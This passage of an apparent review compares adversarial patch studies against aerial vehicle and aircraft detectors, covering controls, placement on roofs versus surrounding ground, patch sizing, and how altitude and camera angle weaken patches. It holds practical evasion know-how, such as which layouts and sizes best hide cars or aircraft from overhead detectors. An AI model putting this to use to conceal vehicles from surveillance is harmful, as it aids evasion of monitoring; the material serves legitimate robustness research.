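| Woo and Lee, car roofs, street | mAP | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Du and colleagues, car roofs, street | AORR | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Du and colleagues, car roofs, car park | AORR | 0 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 58% |

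The optimised patch beats the random one every time, so the pattern matters, but random patches also have a large effect. In Du and colleagues' car park, a randomly coloured patch cut the cars' objectness by half. Adhikari and colleagues tested two sizes of patch on aircraft. About half of the larger patch's effect came from having a patch of that size, a fifth as wide and as long as the aircraft's box, on the aircraft at all, whereas nearly all of the smaller patch's effect came from its pattern. The optimised results alone would show only that the larger patch was much more powerful.

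Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns mainly cause the fall in performance. But in their mAP figures for patches on car roofs, the random pattern alone produced 36 of the 50 percentage points lost, which suggests the opposite. Their AORR figures support the conclusion better, at 29% for the random pattern and 73% for the optimised one. The almost identical results from Du and colleagues are not independent support, because the filming height, cars and frame counts indicate that both papers used the same street footage.

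A control measures more than the effect of covering part of the car. Du and colleagues also laid digital strips of random pattern on the ground around the cars, and these lowered objectness by 0.22 without covering any part of a car. A control can also make a vehicle easier to find. One segmentation model that Shrestha and colleagues tested missed much of a box truck's plain white body, and a grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of views.

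The result also depends on the control. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests against SegFormer-B0, the official control was an ordinary cargo marking, which succeeded in 0.1% of views. Their printable patch beat it by 12.6 or 12.7 percentage points, depending on rounding, but beat a plain grey square by only 4.5 points. The smaller figure is more relevant to an attacker who could use a grey tarpaulin instead.

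Liang and colleagues argue that subtracting the control's miss rate can understate a patch's effect when the control already causes many misses. They instead take only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey square, and report the share in which the patch makes it fail. Suppose a grey square hides 40 of 100 cars, and the patch hides the same 40 and 30 more. The net attack success is 30%, but Liang and colleagues' measure gives 50%, because the patch hid 30 of the 60 cars that the square left visible. Both figures are correct, and readers can work out at least the net if a paper gives both the raw rate and the control rate.

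Subtracting the wrong baseline also distorts results. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, report an "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate with no patch. This removes misses caused by a difficult view, but still includes those that a blank sheet would also have caused. Du and colleagues' printed trial has the same problem, because they compared patched cars only with bare ones.

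### Four detectors and their controls

Shrestha and colleagues' September 2026 study is the clearest test of how much controls matter for detectors. They tested their printable patch, which used only a real printer's colours, and a second patch, which used only an evenly spaced set of colours.

| Detector | Control | Printer's colours: raw rate | Net | Evenly spaced colours: raw rate | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
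| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.019 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.026 |

Raw success ranged from 0.029 to 0.068, the controls ranged from 0.011 to 0.049, and no net value exceeded 0.026. The net values were calculated before rounding, so one of them differs by 0.001 from the result of subtracting the printed figures.

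Out of every 1,000 vehicles that FCOS detected when they were bare, it missed 53 with the patch in the printer's colours and 49 with an ordinary marking. The net effect of optimising the pattern is therefore 0.053 − 0.049 = 0.004, or four vehicles per 1,000. Without the ordinary marking as a control, a reader would attribute all 53 misses to the pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues call the control "optimized" in their abstract but define it in their methods section as the reference design before optimisation. The results fit the methods section, since the control rates are the same for both patches and don't change when the optimisation is repeated.

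These low figures are compatible with the much larger effects in Du and colleagues' tests, where each patch only had to work against one detector in one place. But the controls show that when the raw success rate is only a few per cent, the sheet alone can account for most of it.

### What a sound report contains

A success rate should be reported with the clean detection rate. In Shrestha and colleagues' study, the segmentation model DeepLabv3-R101 had the highest net value, 0.596, but it detected the vehicle in only 678 of 2,534 clean views (27%), while two of the other models detected it in 85 to 88%. The patch therefore made a difference in about 400 views, or 16% of the total. In most of the remaining views, the model missed the vehicle even without the patch.

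The report should also state the confidence threshold and the required IoU, because studies choose them differently. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, while Adhikari and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both used 0.4. Du and colleagues also plot NDR over a range of thresholds, so operators can look up the NDR at the threshold they use.

Results for the control patch should appear in the same table as those for the adversarial patch, with a description of what the control patch showed. A grey square, random static and a realistic marking are different baselines, as the SegFormer-B0 figures show.

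A second optimisation run with the same settings produces a different patch. Shrestha and colleagues ran each optimisation three times. Against SegFormer-B0, the three patches in the printer's colours had success rates from 12.7% to 17.2%, and the main results table happens to contain the lowest. The FCOS figure of 0.053 was also the lowest of three. Using their average of 0.056 instead raises the net figure from 0.004 to 0.007. For one model, repeating the runs reversed the order of the two colour sets.

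Readers need to know how many different vehicles were in the test, because thousands of frames may show only a few. Du and colleagues' patched car park footage has 1,084 frames, or 43 seconds of video at 25 frames per second, and the whole physical trial used three cars. A patch that works on a parked car in one frame will very probably work in the next, so the second frame adds almost no information about whether the patch works on other cars.

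Shrestha and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random samples of the data. They sample whole vehicles instead of individual views because views of the same vehicle are not independent. With only three test vehicles, one sample in nine consists of the same vehicle three times. The resulting ranges are so wide that they can exclude zero effect only if the patch works on all three vehicles.

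The difference is large even in a simple calculation. In a small printed test on model vehicles, Shrestha and colleagues took 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the patch, and the patch never succeeded. If all 21 pairs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

But the photographs came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose once gives 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%.

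## Where the patch is placed and how large it must be

An attacker can place a patch on the vehicle or aircraft, beside it, or on the ground all around it. A patch on the target covers part of it and puts the pattern at the centre of the detection. Because a patch on the ground doesn't cover the target, it works only if the surroundings affect the detector's score. In digital tests the surroundings have a large effect, and against several detectors a patch on the ground works better than one on the target.

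### Small patches on aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues wanted to know how little of an aircraft a patch needs to cover, because a sheet that covers most of it has no advantage over a camouflage net. They attacked a version of YOLOv2 trained on DOTA, and cut the dataset's images into crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They computed each patch on 2,200 crops that showed aircraft and tested it on 850 others. Computing a patch took about 30 hours on one graphics card. They used the detector's output on the clean images as the reference, so average precision (AP) without a patch is 100% by definition.

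They sized each patch as a fraction of the aircraft's bounding box. A patch of size 0.1 is a tenth as wide and a tenth as tall as the box, so it covers 1% of the box's area. They computed patches for five layouts. In a further test, they shrank the pattern computed for the large patch to the size of the small one. For each layout, they also tested a patch of random static of the same size as a control.

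| Layout | Size | Share of box area | AP, random pattern | AP, optimised pattern | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 0.2 | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 0.1 | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 |
| Two smaller patches on the aircraft | 0.075 each | 1.1% | 95.4% | 48.9% | 46.5 |
| Small patch in muted colours | 0.1 | 1% | 94.3% | 77.4% | 16.9 |
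| Large pattern shrunk to the small size | 0.1 | 1% | 93.9% | 70.3% | 23.6 |
| Large patch beside the aircraft | 0.2 | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 |

A patch with 1% of the area of the bounding box was enough to remove most of the detector's average precision. In one test picture of fighter jets, the detector gave all but one of the jets carrying random static a score between 0.45 and 0.78. With the optimised pattern, nearly all the scores were between 0.01 and 0.04, and the highest was 0.14.

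The large patch hides aircraft better than the small one. It leaves a lower AP, and its optimised pattern removes 89% of the AP left by its random control, compared with 60% for the small pattern. Adhikari and colleagues suggest that the small pattern is more powerful because it gains more over its control, but the large random patch had already cut AP to 52.3%, which left less for the optimised pattern to remove. The small patch is attractive because it covers a quarter of the area.

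Two small patches were less effective than the single small patch, even though together they covered slightly more area and might suit an aircraft's irregular surface better. Muting the colours reduced effectiveness much more, which suggests that the patch relies heavily on strong colour.

A patch's effect depends on the relative size for which the attacker computed it. The shrunken pattern gained 23.6 points over its control, less than half the gain of the pattern computed for the small size. An attacker who computes one pattern and prints it at whatever size is convenient would lose much of the effect.

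On a real aircraft, these patches could be several metres wide. For an airliner with a box 36 metres square, the small patch would be 3.6 metres wide and the large one 7.2 metres. The airliner's fuselage is only about 4 metres wide, so the large patch would fit only where the wings join it. The patch would also have to lie over a curved surface, whereas the software pasted it flat. On a fighter 15 metres long and wide, the patches would be 1.5 and 3 metres wide.

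### Matching the patch to the aircraft

A patch of one fixed size cannot suit both airliners and fighters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, point out that a small patch has no effect on a large aircraft, while a large patch completely covers a small one. When the patch covers the whole aircraft, a missed detection is no evidence that the pattern itself works. Their software therefore resizes one pattern for each aircraft, starting from a quarter of the bounding box's width and height and adjusting both with a scaling factor.

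They also used a different loss, which was the confidence part of YOLOv3's training loss with the aircraft deleted from the list of correct answers. Lowering this loss pushes the patch towards making YOLOv3 treat every box where it would have detected an aircraft as background. On DOTA, the patch reduced YOLOv3's AP for aircraft by 48.2 points, from 93.1% to 44.9%. On two other aerial datasets, NWPU VHR-10 and RSOD, AP fell by 23.9 and 20.2 points, so the choice of images affects the result about as much as many of the design choices that these papers compare.

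Lian and colleagues use a similar rule in AP-PA, their adaptive patch method for aircraft. The patch is always square, and its area is a fixed share r of the area of the aircraft's box:

patch width = patch height = √(r × box width × box height)

If r is 0.01, an aircraft with a bounding box of 100 by 64 pixels gets a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Lian and colleagues do not state their value of r, so it is hard to compare their results with those of other patches by area.

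Because the boxes are upright rectangles, sizing a patch by the box also makes its size depend on which way the vehicle or aircraft points, whereas a printed sheet stays the same size. If an aircraft is as long as it is wide, its box is about 29% narrower when it is diagonal in the image, and the software shrinks the patch accordingly. A car's box grows instead. At 45 degrees, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a box 4.45 metres square, and the rule would make its patch 56% wider.

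In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe inconsistent performance across object sizes as a fundamental limitation of aerial patches. They optimise a single patch to work across sizes and report high success rates against three models on MAR20, a collection of aircraft images at many scales.

A patch's resolution can be changed without changing the area it covers. Lian and colleagues computed patches for ten detectors at 50 by 50 pixels and again at 150 by 150, then used software to scale both to fit the aircraft. The 150 by 150 patches were much weaker against YOLOv2, where AP rose from 6.3% to 18.7%, and Swin Transformer, where it rose from 73.6% to 86.5%. They were stronger against SSD, where AP fell from 25.1% to 13.5%. For the other seven detectors, AP changed by less than 7 points. A coarse pattern is therefore usually good enough, and Lian and colleagues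 chose 50 by 50 because they expected a simpler pattern to lose less when printed and photographed.

### Why the surroundings affect a detection

Each layer of a convolutional network computes its output from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. Over many layers, information spreads outwards, so one output at the top depends on a large area of the image. This area is the output's receptive field. For a simple stack of layers, its width in pixels is

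R = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × s

where k is the width of a layer's filter, s is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer's input, and the sum runs over all the layers. A 3-by-3 filter at full resolution widens the field by 2 pixels. At YOLOv2's coarsest scale, where neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, the same filter widens it by 64 pixels, and four such layers add 256.

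At 15 cm per pixel, a car is only about 30 pixels long, and at half a metre per pixel, an airliner 36 metres across spans 72 pixels. Most of the receptive field that a detector uses to score either object is therefore ground. Faster R-CNN classifies each proposed region separately, but the same applies to it because its earlier layers have already mixed in information from outside the region.

A wide receptive field lets an object's surroundings affect its detection score, but training determines how much they do. Aircraft in training images usually stand on aprons and runways, and cars stand on asphalt, often in rows. These surroundings are useful cues when the object has few pixels. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, mapped a detector's attention on unaltered images and concluded that the background around an aircraft plays a key part in detecting it. They also relied on earlier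 work for the claim that a patch is more effective the closer it is to its target.

Shrestha and colleagues' universal patches had almost no effect on parts of a vehicle that they did not cover. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the result came from segmentation models and from patches lying on the vehicle. A detector, by contrast, gives the vehicle a single score, which a surrounding pattern can disturb from several sides at once.

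### Beside and around an aircraft

In Adhikari and colleagues' test, a small patch on top of the aircraft reduced AP to 37.8%, while a large patch with four times the area reduced it only to 83.3% when placed beside the aircraft. Patches beside the aircraft were much more effective in AP-PA. Lian and colleagues centred the patch directly above the aircraft's centre in the image, at a distance proportional to the height of the aircraft's bounding box. Since aircraft point in all directions, the patch was near the nose of some and the wingtip of others.

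The detectors were trained on DOTA, and the patches were computed on RSOD, a smaller collection with clearly separated aircraft. The table shows each detector's AP on images with the patch computed against it. The detectors include five sizes of YOLOv5, from n (smallest) to x (largest). SSD is an older detector that, like YOLO, finds all objects in a single pass, and Swin Transformer uses attention instead of convolutions. AP without a patch is again 100% by definition.

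| Detector | Random pattern on the aircraft | Optimised patch on the aircraft | Optimised patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 55.2% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
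| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

Lian and colleagues report a fall in AP of up to 87.86 points. This is the difference between the random and the optimised pattern on YOLOv2, by far the most vulnerable detector in their table to a patch on the aircraft. On YOLOv5x, the difference is 22.7 points. A patch that hides nearly every aircraft from YOLOv2 may therefore leave most of them visible to a later detector, even when the attacker has full access to that detector.

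The patch beside the aircraft did better than the one on top against seven of the ten detectors. The widest gap, on YOLOv5n, is misleading because the optimisation of the on-aircraft patch probably went wrong. Patches that Lian and colleagues had computed against other detectors worked better on YOLOv5n than the on-aircraft patch computed against it. But the patch beside the aircraft also led by 11 to 18 points on the three largest versions of YOLOv5 and by nearly 16 on Swin Transformer.

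It is unclear why the side patch did so much better here than in Adhikari and colleagues' test. Both groups used the same open-source version of YOLOv2 for DOTA, yet AP was 20.7% here and 83.3% in the other study. They used different images and losses, and Lian and colleagues allowed up to 600 passes through the training images, compared with 200. The patch may also have been larger or closer to the aircraft, but the paper gives neither ratio.

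Lian and colleagues did not test a random pattern beside the aircraft, reasoning that a patch that doesn't cover the target needs no control for occlusion. Such a control would still be useful, because an unfamiliar bright square could disturb the detector whatever its pattern. In Adhikari and colleagues' test, random static beside the aircraft lowered AP by only one point. Random strips around cars had a much larger effect.

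The contextual background attack (CBA) surrounds the aircraft with an adversarial pattern. To make it, Lian and colleagues photographed a model aircraft on a black background and extracted its outline. They kept the pixels inside the outline fixed and optimised only those between the outline and the edges of a square. The aircraft stands on the resulting pattern, which touches it on all sides but does not cover any of it.

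Fitting this floor under the aircraft in existing images was difficult because aircraft differ in shape and the camera's angle varies. The hole in the pattern did not match the real outline, so the pattern covered parts of the aircraft. Lian and colleagues therefore pasted the whole square, including the model aircraft in the middle, beside each real aircraft. The detector could then find two aircraft, one inside the square and one next to it. The loss was the average objectness of all detections plus a smoothness term, so minimising it favoured patterns that hid both aircraft.

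They used the same arrangement for the digital test, so it measures how well the square hides an aircraft standing next to it. In many of the patch and detector combinations they tried, CBA lowered AP more than AP-PA or Thys and colleagues' method did, even though the fixed picture of the model took up part of the square. YOLOv2 was again the easiest detector to fool with patches on the aircraft, and Swin Transformer was the most robust overall. The evidence for the intended arrangement, in which the aircraft stands on the pattern, comes from printed patterns and scale models.

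Surrounding an aircraft requires far more material than covering part of it. A square large enough for a 36-metre airliner has an area of about 1,300 square metres, including the part under the aircraft, compared with 13 square metres for Adhikari and colleagues' small patch. A person looking at the image would very likely notice a patterned floor of this size, although Lian and colleagues criticise patches on the target partly because they may arouse suspicion. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) addresses this visibility problem by adapting adversarial backgrounds to their environment. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) divides the background patch into two segments and optimises each against a different detector, to make the patch work on more detectors.

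### Car roofs and strips on the ground

Du and colleagues compared patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around it. Their roof patch measures 1,189 by 841 millimetres, the size of an A0 sheet. Their ground design has three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, placed along three sides of the car. The fourth side is open so that a driver can park inside the pattern without altering the car.

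Woo and Lee repeated the digital comparison, apparently on the same street footage, and added a version with only the two side strips. The table shows the average share of objectness that the cars lost, before and after subtracting the effect of a random pattern.

| Study and layout | Total area | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, roof | 1.0 m² | 29.0% | 71.2% | 42.2 |
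| Du and colleagues, three strips | 1.9 m² | 22.0% | 81.4% | 59.4 |
| Woo and Lee, roof | 1.0 m² | 29.1% | 72.6% | 43.5 |
| Woo and Lee, three strips | 1.9 m² | 20.7% | 85.5% | 64.9 |
| Woo and Lee, two side strips | 1.3 m² | 15.7% | 67.4% | 51.8 |

The three strips lowered objectness more than the roof patch in both studies. The difference grows when the effects of the random controls are subtracted, because a random sheet on the roof covers part of the car and random strips do not. Two side strips lowered objectness less than the roof patch before this subtraction, but more after it.

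However, the strips also have nearly twice the area of the roof patch. Per square metre, the net effect in Woo and Lee's test is about 44 points for the roof, 34 for three strips and 40 for two. This rough calculation is unfair to the larger designs, since objectness cannot fall by more than 100%. Still, it shows that the strips' advantage could come from their size as much as from their position. Neither study compared a roof patch with ground strips of equal area.

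The two studies' results differ on average precision. In Woo and Lee's test, the roof patch was slightly stronger than the three strips, reducing mean average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the three strips and 10.9% for the two side strips. Du and colleagues found the three strips stronger than the roof patch on both average precision and objectness.

In Woo and Lee's test, three random strips reduced mean average precision to 27.3% without touching the cars, and two reduced it to 39.7%. Some of this fall may come from false boxes on the strips, but the strips also lowered the cars' objectness. The detector evidently depends on the ground next to a car, and almost any unfamiliar pattern there disturbs it.

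Long, narrow strips leave little room for a pattern across their width, which a comparison by area does not show. At 15 cm per pixel, the scale of the images on which Du and colleagues trained their detector, a strip 20 cm wide is only 1.3 pixels across. The roof patch is about 8 by 6 pixels, which leaves some room for a pattern in both directions.

### Practical costs

Ground strips also need room around the car. Du and colleagues did not compute any for their car park because the cars stood so close together that strips around one would have covered parts of its neighbours. An attacker who controls the whole car park could leave gaps between cars, but a single driver could not. A roof patch works in a full car park without the cooperation of neighbouring cars' owners.

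Neighbouring patches can also affect one another. Woo and Lee left the car park out of their digital tests because patches on adjacent cars would have made it hard to isolate the effect of each layout. In the car park, Du and colleagues' software patched every detected car, so the detector's receptive field for each car included its own patch and several others. This may partly explain why a random roof patch removed 51% of objectness in the car park but only 29% in the street, although the height and the camera also differed. A driver who patches only one car in a row may therefore get a weaker effect than the car park results suggest.

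A patch on the roof moves with the car, while ground strips can hide a car only in one parking space and only when it is in the right position within them. The strips also stay behind when the car leaves, showing where someone wanted to hide a vehicle. When Du and colleagues printed both designs, the roof patch was more effective. Patterned ground is better suited to aircraft on an apron, because they park in known positions for long periods and a patch on the aircraft itself would have to be removed before each flight.

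An attacker who prepares the ground must decide how much of it to cover. According to Woo and Lee, *Physical Adversarial Background Patch Against Aerial Object Detection Based on Pareto Efficiency* (Li, Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem with two goals, keeping the patch small and making it effective. A patch is Pareto-efficient if no other patch is smaller and at least as effective, or more effective and no larger. A set of such patches lets the attacker choose between a modest effect from a small area and a stronger effect from a large one.

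*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) goes beyond flat sheets by changing a vehicle's surface texture, its shape, or both, under constraints meant to keep the changes feasible. Changing both fooled the detectors most effectively, but the more practical versions of the attack performed worse across three detector designs.

### Building roofs

Adhikari and colleagues say that buildings and aircraft are too large to hide quickly under camouflage nets, but they tested only aircraft. Very little research covers building roofs, and no one appears to have published a test of a patch meant to hide a building from an overhead object detector. In the nearest equivalent, Czaja and colleagues used patterns 50 metres across to change the label a classifier gave to a whole site.

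Roofs have more room for a patch than cars do. If a patch needed only a tenth of the roof's width and length, as it did with aircraft against YOLOv2, a 40 by 25 metre roof would need a patch of 4 by 2.5 metres. At 30 cm per pixel, that patch would cover about 110 pixels, ten times as many as a one-metre square on a car. It is unknown whether the same fraction would work for buildings, since they vary far more in shape than aircraft do. Hiding a building would also be less useful, because it does not move and older images or maps already show where it is.

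## Altitude, resolution and viewing angle

Flying higher weakens a patch on a car because fewer pixels record it. Fine detail in the pattern disappears, and the remaining blotches appear smaller in the image than the attacker designed them to be. The car shrinks in the image too, so the patch covers the same share of it from any height, but the car's outline is coarser than the pattern on its roof and stays recognisable for longer. At some heights, a detector can therefore find a car that the same patch would hide from a lower-flying drone.

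### The sampling limit

Each camera pixel records the average colour of the area it covers. If several elements of a printed pattern (the small squares of colour that make it up) fall inside that area, their colours blend. Sandesh Shrestha and colleagues, who ran the September 2026 tests in a simulated city, calculate how many elements lie across one image pixel:

elements per pixel = elements across the patch × ground sample distance / width of the patch

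The patch has 256 elements along each 2-metre side. At a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres, each pixel spans about 7 elements in each direction (256 × 0.056 / 2) and blends just over 50 elements into one colour. The model therefore receives the pattern's 65,536 elements as roughly 1,300 pixels.

According to sampling theory, a striped pattern shows up correctly in the image only if each pair of light and dark stripes covers at least two pixels, or about 11 cm here. Finer stripes appear as an even tone or as false, broader stripes. Printing the patch more sharply does not help, because the number of pixels across it depends only on its width and the ground sample distance.

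The simulated camera has a focal length of 711 pixels, so a 2-metre patch seen from directly above at a height of h metres spans 711 × 2 / h pixels. The table also lists the ground sample distances of the COWC and xView datasets.

| View | Ground sample distance | Pixels across a 2 m patch | Pixels on the patch | Elements per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated camera, 20 m | 0.028 m | 71 | 5,050 | 3.6 |
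| Simulated camera, 40 m | 0.056 m | 36 | 1,260 | 7.2 |
| Simulated camera, 60 m | 0.084 m | 24 | 560 | 10.8 |
| COWC | 0.15 m | 13 | 180 | 19.2 |
| xView | 0.30 m | 7 | 44 | 38.4 |

At 30 cm per pixel, the whole patch is reduced to 44 colours. From 40 metres, the patch spans 36 pixels. To span as many pixels in the datasets, it would have to be 5.3 metres wide in COWC and 10.7 metres wide in xView. Both widths are greater than the length of a car.

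A longer lens can offset the effect of flying higher, but software can make the ground sample distance coarser after the photograph is taken. If it shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 before detection, a patch 50 pixels wide shrinks to about 17.

### Height and angle in the simulated city

Sandesh Shrestha and colleagues broke down the success of their printable patch by height. The figures below are for SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, and cover only near-nadir views, so differences in camera angle do not distort the comparison.

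| Height | Vehicles found without the patch | Missed with the patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 68 | 47 | 0.691 |
| 30 to 40 m | 55 | 10 | 0.182 |
| 40 to 50 m | 60 | 4 | 0.067 |
| 50 to 63 m | 55 | 2 | 0.036 |

The success rate fell by a factor of 19 over a range of heights that small drones routinely cover. The top of that range is about half the 400 feet at which Hartnett and colleagues flew most of their desert trial. The ordinary cargo marking used as a control almost never succeeded at any height, so the decline comes from the optimised pattern.

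Sandesh Shrestha and colleagues consider the decline consistent with the sampling limit. However, their software had already blurred the pattern to suit a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres, which this camera reaches at about 40 metres. Below that height, the pattern had little detail too fine for the camera to resolve, yet the biggest drop, from 0.691 to 0.182, occurred there. The decline more likely happened because the remaining blotches shrank in the image. A network's filters span a fixed number of pixels, so a blotch 12 pixels wide from 20 metres activates different filters when it is 4 pixels wide from 60 metres. Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft patch also lost much of its effect when they merely shrank it.

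The value for the lowest altitude band is the least certain. All the views show just three vehicles, and their results differed most at low altitudes.

Success also fell as the camera tilted away from vertical. Tilting the camera leaves fewer pixels on the patch. At a fixed height, a camera viewing a vehicle at a nadir angle θ is farther away by a factor of 1/cos θ, which shrinks the patch in both directions. The roof also turns away from the camera, which narrows the patch by another factor of cos θ in one direction. The number of pixels on the patch is therefore proportional to cos³ θ, and at 60 degrees it is an eighth of the overhead pixel count. The last column of the table gives this fraction for the middle of each band.

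| Nadir angle | Vehicles found without the patch | Attack success rate | Patch pixels, compared with a vertical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 357 | 0.289 | 99% |
| 10° to 20° | 217 | 0.226 | 90% |
| 20° to 30° | 192 | 0.172 | 74% |
| 30° to 40° | 394 | 0.074 | 55% |
| 40° to 50° | 328 | 0.040 | 35% |
| 50° to 60° | 228 | 0.009 | 19% |
| 60° to 70° | 80 | 0.000 | 8% |

The loss of pixels could explain most of this decline. In the 40-to-50-degree band, the patch had about a third of the pixels it had in a vertical view, and success fell to about a seventh. In the height test, a similar loss of pixels between the lowest band and the 40-to-50-metre band cut success to about a tenth.

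Two other causes probably contributed. The attackers optimised the patch only on views within 8 degrees of vertical. A tilted camera also sees the sides of the vehicle, which a roof patch leaves unchanged. A patch optimised on slanted views might work better at those angles, but it would still occupy few pixels in the image.

Two more segmentation models, and a third tested with each of two text prompts, showed the same steady decline with angle. Two others showed no clear trend, with success rates below 0.12 at every angle.

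The four detectors in the study showed no clear trend either. Success rates against them stayed between 0 and 11% at every angle, rising slightly beyond 55 degrees for FCOS and YOLOv8n. Against RetinaNet, the patch succeeded in 3.2% of views at 15 degrees, compared with 2.6% for the control, and in 5.5% at 65 degrees, compared with 5.4%. The patch had little more effect on detectors than an ordinary marking, so there was almost no effect for height or angle to reduce.

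### Three detectors at three heights

*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on detectors, using a dataset built to test how height affects patches. Most earlier drone datasets showed vehicles largely from the side, with blurred roofs, and many did not record the drone's height. The new dataset has 6,284 images showing 90,886 vehicles. A small drone took them from almost directly overhead in California and Ohio, at heights of 50, 70 and 90 metres.

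The team used half of the images to train Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and DETR, a detector that uses attention to predict a set of boxes directly. They pasted one pattern onto the centre of every vehicle, making it 50 pixels wide in the images from 50 metres, 40 in those from 70 metres and 30 in those from 90 metres. A printed sheet of fixed size would shrink slightly more, from 50 pixels to 36 and then 28, so the test somewhat favours the patch at the greater heights. If the drone used its standard lens and the team did not crop the images, the patch corresponds to a sheet about 2 metres wide, wider than many cars.

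Sun and colleagues tried one white-box and two black-box attacks. The white-box attack lowered the scores of the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes, and raised the classification error of DETR and YOLOv8. The black-box attacks used other models instead of a detector. One used CLIP, which rates how well an image matches a text, and made images of patched vehicles match "vehicle" less and "boat" more. The other used a general image classifier and made its internal features for patched vehicles as different as possible from those for unpatched ones.

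The table shows mean average precision for the white-box attack, with each patch tested on the detector it was computed against. Random noise of the same size is the control.

| Detector | Height | No patch | Random noise | Optimised patch | Difference from noise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 m | 95.0% | 93.0% | 17.5% | 75.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 70 m | 94.7% | 93.7% | 29.0% | 64.7 |
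| Faster R-CNN | 90 m | 95.7% | 93.7% | 51.1% | 42.6 |
| DETR | 50 m | 95.2% | 93.8% | 50.7% | 43.1 |
| DETR | 70 m | 93.1% | 91.7% | 73.9% | 17.8 |
| DETR | 90 m | 91.5% | 90.1% | 87.5% | 2.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 50 m | 98.2% | 95.3% | 33.7% | 61.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 70 m | 98.9% | 95.8% | 10.0% | 85.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 90 m | 99.1% | 98.0% | 74.5% | 23.5 |

The patches were least effective at 90 metres against all three detectors, which still found vehicles without patches about as well as at 50 metres. The patches did not always weaken steadily with height, since the one for YOLOv8 worked best at 70 metres.

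The low figures for DETR are partly due to a weak patch. At every height, the patch computed against YOLOv8 reduced DETR's precision more than the patch computed against DETR itself, to 31%, 54% and 86%. But even the YOLOv8 patch had little effect at 90 metres.

The black-box attacks did much worse. The CLIP patch clearly beat random noise only at 70 metres, by 13 points on YOLOv8 and 11 on DETR. The patch based on the classifier's features was about as weak as noise at every height.

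Sun and colleagues also tested the YOLOv8 patch at smaller sizes. The next table rearranges their results by patch width so readers can compare different altitudes at the same number of pixels. The values are YOLOv8's mean average precision, so a lower value means a stronger patch.

| Patch width | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 33.7% | not tested | not tested |
| 40 pixels | 34.7% | 10.0% | not tested |
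| 30 pixels | 84.2% | 39.9% | 74.5% |
| 20 pixels | not tested | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 10 pixels | not tested | not tested | 98.4% |

Patches tended to fail abruptly as they shrank. At 50 metres, narrowing the patch from 50 to 40 pixels made almost no difference, but narrowing it to 30 removed most of its effect. At 20 pixels the patch had no visible effect at either height tested.

Patch strength depends on more than pixel count. A 30-pixel patch was stronger at 70 metres than at 50, probably because it covered a larger share of the vehicle, which appeared smaller. At 90 metres it covered an even larger share but was weaker. The team resized one existing pattern instead of computing a new one for each width, so the mismatch in size may explain some of the loss. They conclude that none of their attacks, which they tested only digitally, worked reliably at all three heights.

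### One pattern for many heights

An attacker who doesn't know how high the drone will fly can compute the patch over a range of heights. In *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took photographs from 25 to 120 metres with a small drone. Their software rescaled the patch to match the height recorded for each photograph, so one pattern had to work at many sizes.

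The table compares their digital test, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, with what appear to be the results of their printed trial. The printed results are labelled as percentages, but values such as 0.45 are almost certainly fractions, so the table shows them converted to percentages.

| Height | YOLOv3, digital | YOLOv3, printed | YOLOv5, digital | YOLOv5, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 40 m | 96% | 45% | 49% | 44% |
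| 45 to 60 m | 94% | 73% | 51% | 50% |
| 65 to 80 m | 95% | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 85 to 100 m | 91% | 24% | 61% | 9% |
| 105 to 120 m | 87% | 12% | 82% | 0% |

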